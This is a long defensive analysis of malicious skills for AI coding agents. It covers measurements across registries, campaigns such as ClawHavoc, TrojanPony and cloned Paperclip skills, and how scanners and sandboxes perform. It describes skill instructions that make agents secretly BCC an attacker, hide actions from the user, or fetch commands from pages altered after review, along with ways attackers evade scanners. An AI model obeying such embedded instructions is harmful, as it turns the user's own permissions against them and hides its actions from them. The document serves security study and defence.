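A sentence in a skill takes effect the next time an agent uses the skill, and the agent acts on it with the permissions of the person who installed the skill. A poisoned document, by contrast, can affect a model only if it gets into a training set and its effect survives later training.

### How an agent carries out a skill

SKILL.md, the main file of a skill, often contains a command with a gap in it. Li and colleagues give the example of a command that runs a calculator script on whatever expression the agent fills in. An agent uses such a skill as follows:

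1. It picks the calculator skill to suit the user's request and reads its SKILL.md.
2. It fills the gap with text from the request, or from an email or web page it is working on.
3. The program that hosts the agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, runs the command on the user's machine with the user's privileges.
4. The host program adds the output to the conversation, and the model reads it before choosing the next step.

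The model reads SKILL.md in the same conversation as the user's request. According to The Hacker News (2026), it gives the skill's instructions roughly the same authority as a request from the user. If the user has connected the agent to an email account, the skill's author can therefore make the agent send emails from that account without stealing a password or finding a software flaw.

Claude Code doesn't run a skill's installation script automatically, but this protects users less than it seems to because skill authors also put installation commands in SKILL.md, where the agent reads them and may run them. Across ClawHub, Li and colleagues found 6.6 to 22.8 times as many risky installation commands in SKILL.md files as in installation scripts. Many of these commands presumably came from honest authors, so an attacker's command to download and run something doesn't stand out.

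### Harm in plain sentences

*Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an email skill that did the same damage as `postmark-mcp`. Its SKILL.md instructed the agent to BCC the attacker's address on emails without asking or telling the user. The malicious part of the skill was a few sentences of English, which the agent carried out with the user's own email tool, whereas in `postmark-mcp` it was a line of code that a programmer could find.

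Other skills interfered with the relationship between the agent and its user. One, Slack Bridge, barred the agent from using its tool for asking the user questions. Another, AI Truthfulness Enforcer, was disguised as a safety tool and contained a claim that its instructions could not be bypassed.

A digest or signature works on a skill just as it does on any other folder of files, but it is less useful for predicting what the skill will do. A package's code largely determines its behavior, so a reviewer can in principle work out its effects from the source. A skill's effects also depend on which model reads it, which other skills the user has installed and what the agent can reach. One model may refuse an instruction that another follows, even though the skill's digest is the same.

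Build provenance is of little use for plain text, but a source attestation can show that a second person approved the wording. That person may still miss a harmful instruction, because it can read like good advice.

### How 98,380 skills became 157

Liu and colleagues made the main measurement of malicious skills, using two community registries, skills.rest and skillsmp.com. These registries mostly list skills found in public GitHub repositories and do not vet them.

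| Stage | What the researchers did | Skills remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Copied every skill the two registries listed in January 2026 | 98,380 |
| Search | Looked for 14 suspicious patterns, using fixed search rules for code and adding a language model for the instructions | 4,287 |
| Test run | Ran each skill several times in an isolated container with fake passwords and keys, and recorded what it did | 762 |
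| Review | Two researchers studied the logs and code, and both had to judge the skill malicious | 157 |

The review mattered because many skills that looked malicious were legitimate. Most of the 605 that the reviewers did not confirm as malicious were tools such as password managers and network security testers, which need to handle secrets or probe systems. The registries later removed all 157 confirmed malicious skills.

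The researchers labelled 632 instances of attack techniques in those 157 skills. The most common technique, with 159 instances, was downloading a program from elsewhere and running it. Another 119 instances involved manipulating the agent's behaviour, for example to stop it warning the user, and 112 involved collecting passwords and access keys.

SKILL.md contained 532 of the 632 instances (84.2%), and executable code only 8.5%. Most of the instances in SKILL.md were still conventional attacks, which their authors had written into the text file instead of a script. Only 209 of the 632 instances (33.1%) were attacks on the agent's instructions or context, so at least 323 of those in SKILL.md were conventional.

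A tool that reads only scripts will miss most of the harm, but one that also searches SKILL.md for download commands could find a lot of it. Attacks that rely only on persuading the agent are harder to detect, but they were rarer. Of the 157 skills, 110 downloaded and ran outside code without trying to override the agent's instructions, while 16 tried to override the instructions without downloading and running outside code.

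One attacker strongly affects all these averages, with 85 of the 157 skills and 370 of the 632 instances. Each of the 85 skills imitated a different brand and contained the same 26 lines of text. In those lines, the attacker assured users that their credentials were never transmitted, while the skill installed a script from the attacker's server. Comparing new skills with each other would probably have exposed this campaign quickly.

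The true number of malicious skills is higher than 157, but how much higher is hard to know. Liu and colleagues re-examined 413 of the 4,130 unconfirmed candidates and found that they had missed an attack in 1.9% of the sample, which would mean about 80 more across all the unconfirmed candidates. Another 93.2% of the sample contained triggers that nothing had set off within the 60-second limit for a run. If most of those triggers were malicious, the total would be in the thousands, but the researchers did not establish what the triggers would have done.

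### Why the ClawHub counts are higher

In early February 2026, Koi, the company that exposed `postmark-mcp`, reported that 341 of the 2,857 skills on ClawHub were malicious. An AI agent helped with the audit, and a researcher, Oren Yomtov, checked every finding. Koi attributed 335 of the malicious skills to a single campaign it named ClawHavoc.

A typical ClawHavoc skill offered something like a cryptocurrency tracker or YouTube summaries, with professional-looking documentation that listed a helper program under "Prerequisites". Windows users had to download a password-protected archive, and the password stopped antivirus software from scanning the contents. Mac users had to copy a command from a text-sharing site. The command installed Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month to steal saved passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets.

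A few skills outside the campaign were subtler. Two worked as betting market search tools, but a line in the middle of their code gave the attacker control of the machine whenever the user ran a search.

OpenSourceMalware, which keeps records of malicious software, counted 386 malicious skills published between 31 January and 2 February. The skills shared a server address that also appears in Koi's report, so the two firms were probably counting much the same campaign. Koi later raised its total to 824 as ClawHub grew.

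| Count | Registry | Date in 2026 | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | skills.rest, skillsmp.com | January | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |
| Koi | ClawHub | Early February | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| Koi, updated | ClawHub | 16 February | Over 10,700 | 824 | About 7.7% |

Unit 42 cites an even higher figure from the security company Bitdefender, which found malicious code in about 17% of the skills it analysed from the first weeks.

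The share of skills that Koi first reported as malicious is more than 70 times the share Liu and colleagues found, mostly because of ClawHavoc. Without ClawHavoc, Koi would have found six malicious skills, or 0.2% of ClawHub at the time. Without their own largest attacker, Liu and colleagues would have found 72, or 0.07%. The remaining threefold difference is not surprising with such small numbers. The headline percentages mainly reflect how active one or two attackers had been on a particular site.

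The dates matter too, because Liu and colleagues collected their skills in January and the ClawHub attacks took off at the very end of that month. ClawHub was also so small then that one campaign made up an eighth of its skills.

The definitions also differ. Liu and colleagues counted a skill only if it behaved harmfully in a test run, while Koi also counted skills by the tactics they shared. The test containers ran Linux, so a skill that offered malware only for Windows and Macs might well have done nothing in them and gone uncounted.

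These shares don't measure a user's chance of installing a malicious skill. That chance depends on which skills people find and choose, and attackers work hard to influence both.

### Change after review

A review covers only what the reviewer saw, and the instructions an agent follows can change afterward. The author can edit the skill, or whoever controls a web page it links to can edit that page. The review result may still be displayed next to the skill even though it no longer applies. Pinning blocks edits to the skill but not to the linked pages.

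#### AIR's test with a linked page

In June 2026 the security company AIR published a demonstration that relied on a linked page. AIR's researchers wrote a skill called `brand-landingpage`, which interviewed users about their brand and built a web page with Stitch, Google's design tool.

Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, went through the file and found no malicious line. The setup steps required the agent to treat the Stitch documentation as the authority, install the software if it was missing, handle the technical details without bothering the user, and never display the user's access key. These are reasonable instructions for a new tool that changes often. The only problem was the documentation's address, `stitch-design.ai`, which belonged to AIR. Google's tool is at `stitch.withgoogle.com`.

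The Hacker News describes what AIR did next:

1. It submitted the skill to a GitHub collection with 156 skills and about 36,000 stars, which are GitHub's equivalent of likes. The maintainers accepted it after a few days, so the skill appeared under the collection's star count.
2. It advertised the skill on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.
3. While the link still led to the real Stitch documentation, scanners from Cisco, NVIDIA and the registry skills.sh marked the skill as safe.
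4. Once enough people had installed it, AIR replaced the linked page with one that told agents to download and run a script.

The script only sent the user's email address to AIR. AIR says the script reached about 26,000 agents, some on company accounts. Nobody has confirmed that number, and AIR had a reason to want a large one because it was launching its own skill marketplace. The method would be just as worrying with a tenth of the victims, because it doesn't depend on scale.

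Provenance evidence would not have helped much. A signature on the skill would have been valid, and a source attestation could have recorded that the collection's maintainers accepted it. Both would have stayed correct after AIR changed the page. The maintainers might have caught the wrong address, but only if they knew or looked up where Google hosts Stitch.

Attackers can also use a linked page to change data instead of commands. Unit 42 found a ClawHub skill called `money-radar`, which gave advice on banks and brokers. The skill required the agent to fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website before every answer and recommend them through links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the advice at any time without editing the skill, and no malware reached the user's machine.

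#### Cloned skills that turned malicious

Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes an attacker who edited the skills themselves. The makers of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, publish skills for it in the GitHub organisation `paperclipai`. On 2 July 2026 the attacker created a lookalike organisation, `getpaperclipai`, and copied the whole project into it.

| Date | Event |
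|---|---|
| 5 July | The copied skills, still identical to the originals, appear on skills.sh and start to collect installs |
| 6 July | The attacker adds malicious code elsewhere in the repository |
| 11 July | The attacker adds a malicious setup guide to the skills, which reach number 8 on the site's trending list the same day |
| 13 July | The attacker publishes a malicious package on PyPI, and researchers spot it in under two hours |
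| 20 July | The attacker publishes another, and researchers spot it within an hour |
| 2 August | skills.sh and GitHub remove the skills and repositories within 12 hours of Zenity's report |

A reviewer on 5 July would have been right to call the skills clean. After 11 July, a hurried reviewer could have missed the change because the main files still described ordinary tasks. The harmful command was in a separate setup guide, which the agent opened only if it needed to install or start Paperclip. Several skills didn't contain the command and instead sent the agent to another skill that linked to the guide.

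The guide claimed its method was the only supported way to install Paperclip and warned agents against the genuine npm package. Its command downloaded a script, ran it and deleted it. On a Mac or Linux machine, the script searched 127 places for passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets.

The skills had more than 1.7 million installs by 2 August, but that figure is the sum of the counters for several related skills and includes repeat installs. Zenity does not know how many people the attack affected.

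Researchers found each of the same attacker's PyPI packages within two hours, while the malicious skills were up for three weeks before Zenity noticed them. This is only one attacker, but the difference suggests that outside researchers watch PyPI much more closely than skills.sh. The second PyPI package also shows a weakness in trusted publishing. The public source code was a harmless decoy, and the publishing workflow fetched a file that the attacker had uploaded by hand and passed it to PyPI. An attestation for that file would have named the right repository and workflow, but the file wasn't built from the source code there, so reviewing that code wouldn't have revealed the attack.

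Zenity also found dozens of other dangerous skills and, as TechRadar reports, hundreds of empty listings that someone had created to reserve names. An empty listing will pass any review, and its owner can fill it in later.

### TrojanPony and the signed updater

In the TrojanPony campaign, which AIR reported in November 2026, the attacker copied popular coding skills such as ponytail, kept them working and offered them as improved versions. The copies included malware from the start, so the attacker didn't need to change them after review.

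The total of 487 GitHub repositories includes more than skills. IT之家's *速查：专盯AI Skills的新型攻击肆虐网络，超480个开源仓库沦陷* (2026) gives the breakdown:

| Kind of repository | Number |
|---|---|
| Surviving copies of the malicious skills | 413 |
| Repositories connected with a fake PC version of the game GTA VI | 51 |
| A legitimate developer's repositories that the attacker had broken into | 20 |
| Fake AI desktop programs | 3 |

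GitHub stars were a poor guide here too. Five of the malicious repositories had 2,482 stars between them, and AIR suspects that the attacker inflated the number. The account that first published the skills is gone, but deleting it did not remove other people's copies.

The malware started with a program that had a valid signature. According to ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026), each skill included the real updater for Notepad++, a text editor, under a different name. When the updater starts, it loads a library of supporting code from its own folder, where the attacker had put a malicious library with the expected filename. The genuine updater therefore ran the attacker's code. In one skill this happened during installation, and in another every time the agent used the skill.

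The signature proved that nobody had altered the updater, but it did not cover the file that the updater loaded. A user who checked only the signed file would have found nothing wrong, although any Windows program in a folder of writing instructions for an AI agent should raise suspicion.

On 26 November, one of the malicious skills was still on skills.sh with three independent security audits, all marked as passed.

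### What registries offer

Scanning is the most visible control that registries have adopted. After the first attacks, ClawHub began checking skills with VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus programs, and with ClawScan, which analyses code. It blocks downloads of any skill they flag as malicious. In June it announced that NVIDIA would help with the scanning and document what each skill does. Between February and May, Unit 42 found five malicious skills that ClawHub's checks had not blocked, and ClawHub deleted them after Unit 42 reported them.

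Identity checks look much weaker. Neither ClawHub nor skills.sh appears to require signatures or to verify that publishers are who their names suggest. The lookalike Paperclip organisation reached the trending list on skills.sh, which a working identity check should have prevented.

If a skill is in a GitHub repository, users can pin it to a commit without the registry's help. The table includes controls that registries could add.

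| Control | Where it exists | Attack it blocks | Attack it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic scan | ClawHub, skills.sh | Known malware in the skill's files | AIR's linked page |
| Removal after a report | ClawHub, skills.sh | New installs of a skill known to be malicious | Copies that people have already installed or republished |
| Pinned commit | Skills in Git repositories | The Paperclip clones' change on 11 July | A skill that is malicious from the start, such as TrojanPony's |
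| Verified publisher | Apparently not in general use | `getpaperclipai` posing as Paperclip | A malicious author using their own name |
| Signature from the author | Apparently not in general use | A file altered by someone other than the author | Anything the author meant to include |

Pinning would have protected someone who installed a Paperclip clone before 6 July and never updated it. Their copy would still have come from a stranger, but it would have been harmless. Someone who pinned the clone on 12 July would have kept the malicious version.

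Verified publishers would be the most valuable addition, because so many of these attacks depended on borrowed names. ClawHavoc alone included 29 skills with names close to ClawHub's own. Verification would have failed for the 20 repositories that the TrojanPony attacker took over with a stolen GitHub token, since they belonged to a real developer with a good reputation. Signing might have failed too, because the attacker had enough access to add a workflow to those repositories, and a GitHub workflow is all that Sigstore needs to issue a certificate in a repository's name.

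AIR's skill reached users through a collection that already had a good reputation. A badge for the collection's owner would have made the skill look safer, so a registry that verifies publishers also needs to show who wrote each skill.

### A signed skill that links to an unsigned page

Suppose a company signs a skill for its own software, and SKILL.md contains a link to the installation guide on the company's website. The user checks the signature, confirms the company's identity and pins the skill's digest. These checks establish that the company chose that address, but not what the page there contains today.

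The signature doesn't verify the instructions that the skill fetches from the company's website, just as signing a list of image addresses doesn't verify the images unless the list includes a digest for each one. If the company lets the domain lapse, a stranger can buy it and write new instructions for every agent that uses the skill. An employee with access to the website could do the same without the signing key.

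The website's certificate is the only evidence left at that point, and it shows just that the page came from that domain. AIR could easily have had a valid certificate for `stitch-design.ai`. The command in the fake Paperclip guide even included an option that turned off the certificate check.

The company could close the gap by copying the guide into the skill's folder and signing everything together, so that the agent would read only what the company had signed. But guides for new software go out of date quickly, and AIR's skill was believable because it makes sense to consult the latest documentation. The company would have to release a new version of the skill whenever the guide changed, and users who had pinned the old version would have to update.

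Another option is to keep the link and record the page's digest in the signed skill. This has the same drawback, and even a spelling correction would make the check fail. The program that hosts the agent would also have to do the checking, because the agent might skip a check that was only written in SKILL.md.

If neither option is practical, the host program can at least ask the user before it runs any command that came from an outside page. The skill's author should not control whether the user is asked, since AIR's skill included an instruction not to involve the user. People who see such requests all day will approve most of them without reading, so limiting what the agent can access also helps.

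A reviewer can check fairly quickly whether a skill points to outside content by listing every outside address in its folder, including those in secondary files and scripts. If there are none, a pinned digest fixes everything the author supplied, so a careful review stays valid. If there are any, accepting the skill also means trusting whoever controls those addresses for as long as the skill stays installed.

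## Scanning before installation: how much a clean result tells you

Few people read every file in a skill before they install it. Most rely on a scanner, a tool that checks a component's contents for signs of malicious behavior without running it. A skill with a clean result can still be malicious, as one of the TrojanPony skills had passed three audits. The value of a clean result depends on how many malicious skills the scanner misses and how common they are in the registry.

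### Three kinds of scanner

The simplest scanners match patterns. They search a skill's files for text that often appears in malware, such as a command that downloads a script and runs it. Antivirus programs similarly compare files with the traits of known malware. VirusTotal combines about seventy antivirus engines and reputation services, according to *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026).

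Pattern matching is fast, and a person can check which rule caused an alarm. But it can't determine a command's purpose. *SkillsMetric* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a command that deletes the user's projects folder. A legitimate clean-up script could contain the same kind of command.

A second kind of scanner asks a language model what the skill does. In February VirusTotal (2026) added a review of this kind, using Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The model reads SKILL.md and then any scripts the skill refers to, and summarises what the skill does, regardless of what it claims to do. Unlike a pattern matcher, a model can recognise a harmful instruction written in plain English. But *MALSKILLS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) warns that a harmless-sounding description or instructions embedded in the skill can mislead the model.

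Hybrid scanners extract facts first and then reason over them. Wang and colleagues built one called MalSkills to detect attacks that no single file reveals. Their example is a skill for solving remote-access problems. SKILL.md tells the agent to prepare a diagnostic bundle, a configuration file adds the user's Amazon cloud credentials to the bundle, and a script sends it to an outside server. Taken alone, each step could belong to an honest tool. MalSkills works as follows:

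1. It lists the sensitive operations in the skill, such as reading a file, running a command or contacting a server. Fixed rules find the obvious ones. A language model looks for others, including any that appear only in prose, and has to report facts with line numbers instead of a verdict.
2. It works out what each operation acts on and links operations that handle the same data. In the example, this connects the credentials file to the upload.
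3. It compares the linked operations with known attack patterns, and a language model judges whether they are malicious in context.

MalSkills still misses attacks that involve no clear sensitive operation, such as documentation that persuades the user to download something elsewhere.

All three kinds have the gap that AIR exploited with its linked page. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* explains that the scanners AIR tested analyse only the package they are given.

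A person who also reads the skill may still approve it without seeing everything the agent will read. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (October 2026) covers this problem, as part of a series for which the company analysed 35,878 skills.

Hiding an instruction makes it less reliable. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) generated malicious skills and gave them to a live agent. The agent visibly reacted to the attack, by obeying or refusing, in 62.5% of the skills with hidden instructions, compared with 89.7% of those whose whole stated purpose served as the disguise.

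### How scanners perform in tests

Chen and colleagues tested how much pattern matching can detect. They made 266 malicious skills covering 16 types of attack, mostly by inserting an attack into a real skill, and mixed them with 2,000 harmless ones. Besides matching patterns, their scanner looks for statistical signs of encoded content and traces data from where a program reads it to where it sends it.

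At its normal threshold, the scanner caught 62% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged about 5% of the harmless ones. It caught 93% of the skills that sent data to an attacker, but none of the 11 that destroyed files or permissions on the user's machine. It caught 5 of the 12 that manipulated the agent through prose, and only because those five contained blocks of code. It missed attacks of these last two types because they use ordinary commands or ordinary sentences. The rates for individual types are rough, since some types had few samples.

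MalSkillBench is a much larger test. Guo and colleagues collected 703 malicious skills that attackers had published on ClawHub and generated another 3,214, keeping only those whose attack took effect when an agent ran them. They added 27 samples from the scanners' own test suites. They used 4,000 of the most downloaded skills on ClawHub as the harmless set. They ran nine scanners in 12 configurations, six of which appear below.

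| Scanner | Method | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, full mode | Patterns and language model | 98.4% | 23.4% |
| Cisco, with model | Patterns and language model | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| Tencent AI-Infra-Guard | Language model | 86.6% | 15.5% |
| Cisco, patterns only | Patterns | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| Snyk | Patterns | 28.7% | 2.1% |
| VirusTotal | Antivirus engines | 21.6% | 0.1% |

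The scanners that use a language model catch far more malicious skills, but they also raise many more false alarms, because harmless skills often install programs, run commands and ask for access keys. A high catch rate can't be judged without the false alarm rate. Attention Tracker, a prompt injection detector that Guo and colleagues also tested, flagged every malicious skill, but it also flagged all 4,000 harmless ones.

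VirusTotal's true false alarm rate is probably higher than the tiny one measured here. The harmless skills had already passed ClawHub's screening, which includes VirusTotal, so most of the harmless skills that VirusTotal would wrongly flag may never have entered the test.

Scanners that use language models also miss attacks, especially those written as instructions. Tencent's scanner caught 99% of attacks in code but 75% of attacks in instructions. It caught only 36% of skills that told the agent to put biased or false content in its answers, and Cisco's scanner, with its model, caught 32%. Legitimate skills also include instructions on how to answer, so the scanner has to determine whether an instruction serves the user.

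#### Why the choice of test matters

On the 703 real malicious skills alone, VirusTotal's catch rate rose from 21.6% to 87.9%, while the rate for Tencent's scanner fell to 74.0%. The real skills were much less varied than the generated ones. Two accounts had published 81% of them, and 86% told the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite. These prerequisites are the kind of conventional malware that antivirus engines recognise. VirusTotal caught 99% of the real skills that delivered malware but only 9% of those that stole credentials.

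The higher figure is a better guide to the attacks people have met so far, and the lower one to how well VirusTotal would work if attackers changed their methods.

Ou, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLLITE*, found similar variation. They built a scanner for firms that don't want to send private code to an outside service. It runs a small language model on the firm's own computers, takes 19 to 29 seconds per skill, and compares what the skill does with what its stated purpose requires. In each of three collections of test skills, it wrongly flagged about 5% of the harmless ones, but it caught 96%, 87% and 74% of the malicious ones. The lowest figure was for the 157 real malicious skills that Liu and colleagues had confirmed.

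A rival scanner, SkillWard, caught 82%, 61% and 7% in the same three collections, so a firm that had seen only the first figure would have greatly overestimated how much it catches.

The choice of language model matters too. Wang and colleagues tested MalSkills on 100 malicious skills from publicised ClawHub attacks and 100 popular harmless ones, changing only its language model.

| Model | Malicious skills caught (of 100) | Harmless skills wrongly flagged (of 100) |
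|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 92 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 95 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5 | 78 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 71 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70 | 14 |

Knowing a scanner's name is not enough to interpret its result. If the company changes the scanner's model to save money, the same clean label could mean something quite different.

Wang and colleagues also removed parts of MalSkills to see which mattered. Without the language model's final judgement, MalSkills wrongly flagged 49 of the 100 harmless skills instead of 5. Without the fixed rules that extract operations, it caught only 27 of the malicious skills. Removing either of the other two main parts made almost no difference. However, the known attacks in this test were fairly explicit, and detecting subtler ones might require those parts.

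### Malicious, vulnerable and over-privileged skills

A scanner may flag a skill for any of three quite different reasons:

- **It is malicious.** Its author wants to harm the user, as with the ClawHavoc skills that installed password stealers.
- **It is vulnerable.** Its author is honest but made a mistake that someone else can exploit, such as pinning a package with a known security flaw.
- **It is over-privileged.** It has more access than its job requires. A skill that formats text but can also read the user's email may never do any harm, but an attacker who took control of it could do much more.

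Malicious, vulnerable and over-privileged skills need different responses, and a single risk score doesn't show which response is appropriate. Someone who has run a malicious skill should remove it and replace any passwords or keys it could have read. A vulnerable skill usually needs an update, and an over-privileged one needs tighter permissions.

It also makes published figures easy to misread. Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* found a critical security issue in 534 skills, or 13.4% of those it examined. It also reported that at least eight skills that people had confirmed as malicious could still be installed from ClawHub. Guo and colleagues cite Snyk's work for 76 malicious payloads, while Wang and colleagues cite it for 1,467. The larger number probably includes skills with any security flaw.

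Powerful abilities are normal for skills, so they aren't evidence of malice. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found signs of at least one privileged ability, such as running commands or using the network, in 85% of the ClawHub skills the researchers could read. They used a simple text search that a web address could trigger, so this doesn't mean that 85% of skills have too much access. When Chen and colleagues scored 138,133 real skills for risk, most of the highest-scoring ones were legitimate security tools.

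### What disagreement between scanners means

Koc and colleagues compared three scanners on the latest versions of 67,453 ClawHub skills: VirusTotal, NVIDIA's SkillSpector and a pattern matcher. SkillSpector combines patterns with a language model to look for risky instructions and excessive access. Only 468 skills (0.69%) were flagged by all three scanners. Of the skills flagged by at least one, 81.9% were flagged by only one.

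Koc and colleagues argue that the scanners disagree because they look for different things. ClawHub's own reviewer, ClawScan, rated 206 skills malicious and 25,504 suspicious. VirusTotal flagged 73% of the malicious group and SkillSpector only 7%, but SkillSpector flagged 75% of the suspicious group. A SkillSpector warning often means a skill could do a lot of damage if something went wrong, and SkillSpector's developers don't intend it as an accusation.

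This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is partly circular. ClawScan is a language model that receives the three scanners' results before it produces its own rating, so its ratings aren't independent evidence of which scanner was right. The researchers also work for NVIDIA or the OpenClaw Foundation, and ClawHub is the foundation's project, so they have some interest in an explanation in which no scanner is at fault.

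Xiong and Zhang compared a similar set of three scanners with human judgement. The scanners gave conflicting results for 38% of 61,990 ClawHub skills. Two reviewers then studied 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results and decided which ones raised a concern that deserved a person's attention. The scanners had individually flagged between 22% and 61% of the skills that the reviewers found concerning.

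This test is harsh on a malware scanner because the reviewers were looking for more than malware. The rates also cover only the 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly, not all of ClawHub. Even so, the best of the three scanners missed nearly four in ten of the skills that worried the reviewers, so specialisation can't fully explain the misses.

Requiring several scanners to agree is therefore a poor rule. On another registry, skills.sh, *Context Matters* (2026) compared five scanners on 27,111 skills and found 33 that all five had flagged. Acting only on unanimous warnings would mean ignoring almost all of them, but rejecting every skill with even one warning would rule out many good ones. Asking which scanner flagged a skill and what it found is more useful.

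### Why the share of malicious skills matters

Suppose a scanner catches 95% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. These rates are invented for illustration, but MalSkills came close to them in its own test. The table applies them to Liu and colleagues' count of malicious skills in two community registries and Koi's count in ClawHub, both from the previous section. The two counts use different definitions of malicious, so the table illustrates the arithmetic but can't be used to compare the registries' safety.

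| | Two community registries | ClawHub, early February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | 98,380 | 2,857 |
| Malicious | 157 | 341 |
| Malicious and caught | 149 | 324 |
| Malicious and missed | 8 | 17 |
| Harmless but flagged | 4,911 | 126 |
| Share of alarms that are true | About 3% | About 72% |
| Chance that an unscanned skill is malicious | 1 in 627 | 1 in 8 |
| Chance that a skill with a clean result is malicious | About 1 in 12,000 | About 1 in 140 |

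Most of the scanner's alarms on ClawHub in early February were worth acting on. On the community registries, 97 of every 100 skills the same scanner flags are harmless, because there are so many harmless skills to flag by mistake. A reviewer who keeps finding nothing wrong will soon stop looking carefully.

Clean results are right more often than alarms, and more than 99% of the time on both the community registries and ClawHub. But on the community registries, assuming a skill was harmless without scanning it would also have been right more than 99% of the time. A clean scan lowers the risk that a skill is harmful by a factor of about 19 on the community registries and 17 on ClawHub. The remaining risk on ClawHub is still more than 80 times higher, at 1 in 140, which is a lot for a skill that will run with someone's passwords.

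When malicious skills are rare, the chance that a skill is malicious despite a clean scan is roughly the share of skills that are malicious multiplied by the scanner's miss rate. A clean result therefore means very little if the scanner misses most attacks. If VirusTotal performed as it did on the full MalSkillBench test, a clean result on ClawHub in early February would have lowered the risk only from 1 in 8 to about 1 in 10. If it performed as well as it did on real attacks, where its catch rate was higher, the risk would have fallen to about 1 in 60. The user would therefore need to know what kind of attack to expect to judge how much a clean VirusTotal result lowered the risk.

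Wang and colleagues ran MalSkills on 150,108 skills from seven registries. It flagged 620, and manual review confirmed 400 of these as malicious. Because malware was rare in the registries, only about 65% of the alarms were correct, compared with 95% in the test where half the skills were malicious.

The drop would have been far worse at the test's false alarm rate of 5%, with MalSkills wrongly flagging about 7,500 skills instead of 220. The difference may be because the harmless skills in the test were popular ones, which may do more things that look risky than the average skill does. A scanner's false alarm rate can change as much between collections as its catch rate. Of the 400 malicious skills, 262 came from registries that said they already had security checks, so those checks had not kept them out.

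The arithmetic assumes that the scanner is equally likely to catch every malicious skill. But anyone can use the scanners in MalSkillBench, so an attacker can keep testing and rewriting a skill until it passes. The 5% of malicious skills that a scanner misses will then include those from the most careful attackers. A second scanner helps most if it checks for different things than the first does.

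## Sandboxing: watching and limiting a component after installation

A sandbox is a confined environment in which a component runs. Testers use sandboxes for observation. They run the component, record what it does and decide whether to accept it. Users can also use sandboxes for confinement, which limits the damage a component can do while it works for them, whether or not they trust it.

Observation and confinement are different protections, but people easily confuse them because the same software can do both. A skill that behaved well in a test has no limits on it once installed on an ordinary laptop, and a confined skill may still be malicious. In the case of the email skill that secretly copied messages to an attacker, a tester using a practice mailbox would have noticed the extra recipient. Allowing the skill to contact only the mail server would not have stopped the copies, because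 they went out through that server.

### Watching a skill run

Liu and colleagues, who found the 157 malicious skills, used a fairly typical procedure:

1. They put each suspicious skill in an isolated Linux container, away from any real user's files.
2. They planted decoy credentials there, namely fake access keys for online services and fake SSH keys, which programmers use to log in to servers.
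3. A language model wrote three requests for the skill (one typical, one unusual and one adversarial), and they ran the skill three to five times.
4. They recorded file activity, network traffic and the programs' requests to the operating system.
5. They compared the recording with the skill's description.

Of the 157 malicious skills, 115 did something their descriptions gave no hint of, most often contacting an undocumented internet address.

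Decoy credentials have no legitimate use, so if one turns up in outgoing traffic, something in the container took it. Most traffic is encrypted, and the tester has to decrypt it to see the decoy. According to *Trust Me, Import This* (2026), a commercial service called SandyClaw decrypts traffic inside its sandbox. Reading a decoy without sending it is weaker evidence of theft, since a backup skill reads every file it finds.

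The tester also has to separate what the skill did from what the agent would have done anyway. In *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) repeated some of their tests without the skill, and the agent ran shell commands and read the computer's settings every time. A tester who had run the tests only with the skill installed might well have blamed the skill for those actions.

*SkillSentry* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by running each task four times, with the skill alone, a decoy alone, both, and neither. The table shows what the four runs might look like for a malicious skill supposedly meant to format documents.

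| | Without the skill | With the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary folder | Formats the document | Formats the document |
| Same folder with a fake password file | Formats the document | Formats the document and **uploads the passwords** |

SkillSentry, a tool that tests skills with decoys, first reads a skill's files to work out which decoys might trigger suspicious behaviour. If an upload happens only when both the skill and the decoy are present, the skill must have caused it. SkillSentry counts only completed actions and ignores the agent's own account of what it did. If a run never reaches the suspicious behaviour, SkillSentry reports "unresolved" instead of a clean result.

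In its developers' tests, SkillSentry's main advantage was against disguised attacks. On the MalSkillBench skills, Skill Vetter, a scanner that only reads the files, did about as well as SkillSentry. But after the researchers rewrote harmful skills to hide their purpose, Skill Vetter caught no more than 22% in any of four tests, while SkillSentry caught between 76% and 100%. However an attacker rewords a skill that steals passwords, the skill still has to send them off the machine. SkillSentry wrongly flagged 18% of the harmless skills in one of those tests.

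### How many runs are enough

A skill's behaviour depends on the model that reads it and can vary with the wording of the request or by chance. When Guo and colleagues ran their generated skills, the attack worked in 94.5% of those with harmful code but 75.8% of those with harmful instructions.

Suppose that a skill does harm in a fraction *q* of runs. One run shows nothing with probability 1 − *q*, and *k* independent runs all show nothing with probability (1 − *q*)^*k*. The chance of seeing the harm at least once is therefore

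1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*

| Share of runs with harm (*q*) | Chance of seeing it in 5 runs | In 20 runs | In 300 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 5 |
| 10% | 41% | 88% | Over 99.9% | 29 |
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 26% | 2,995 |

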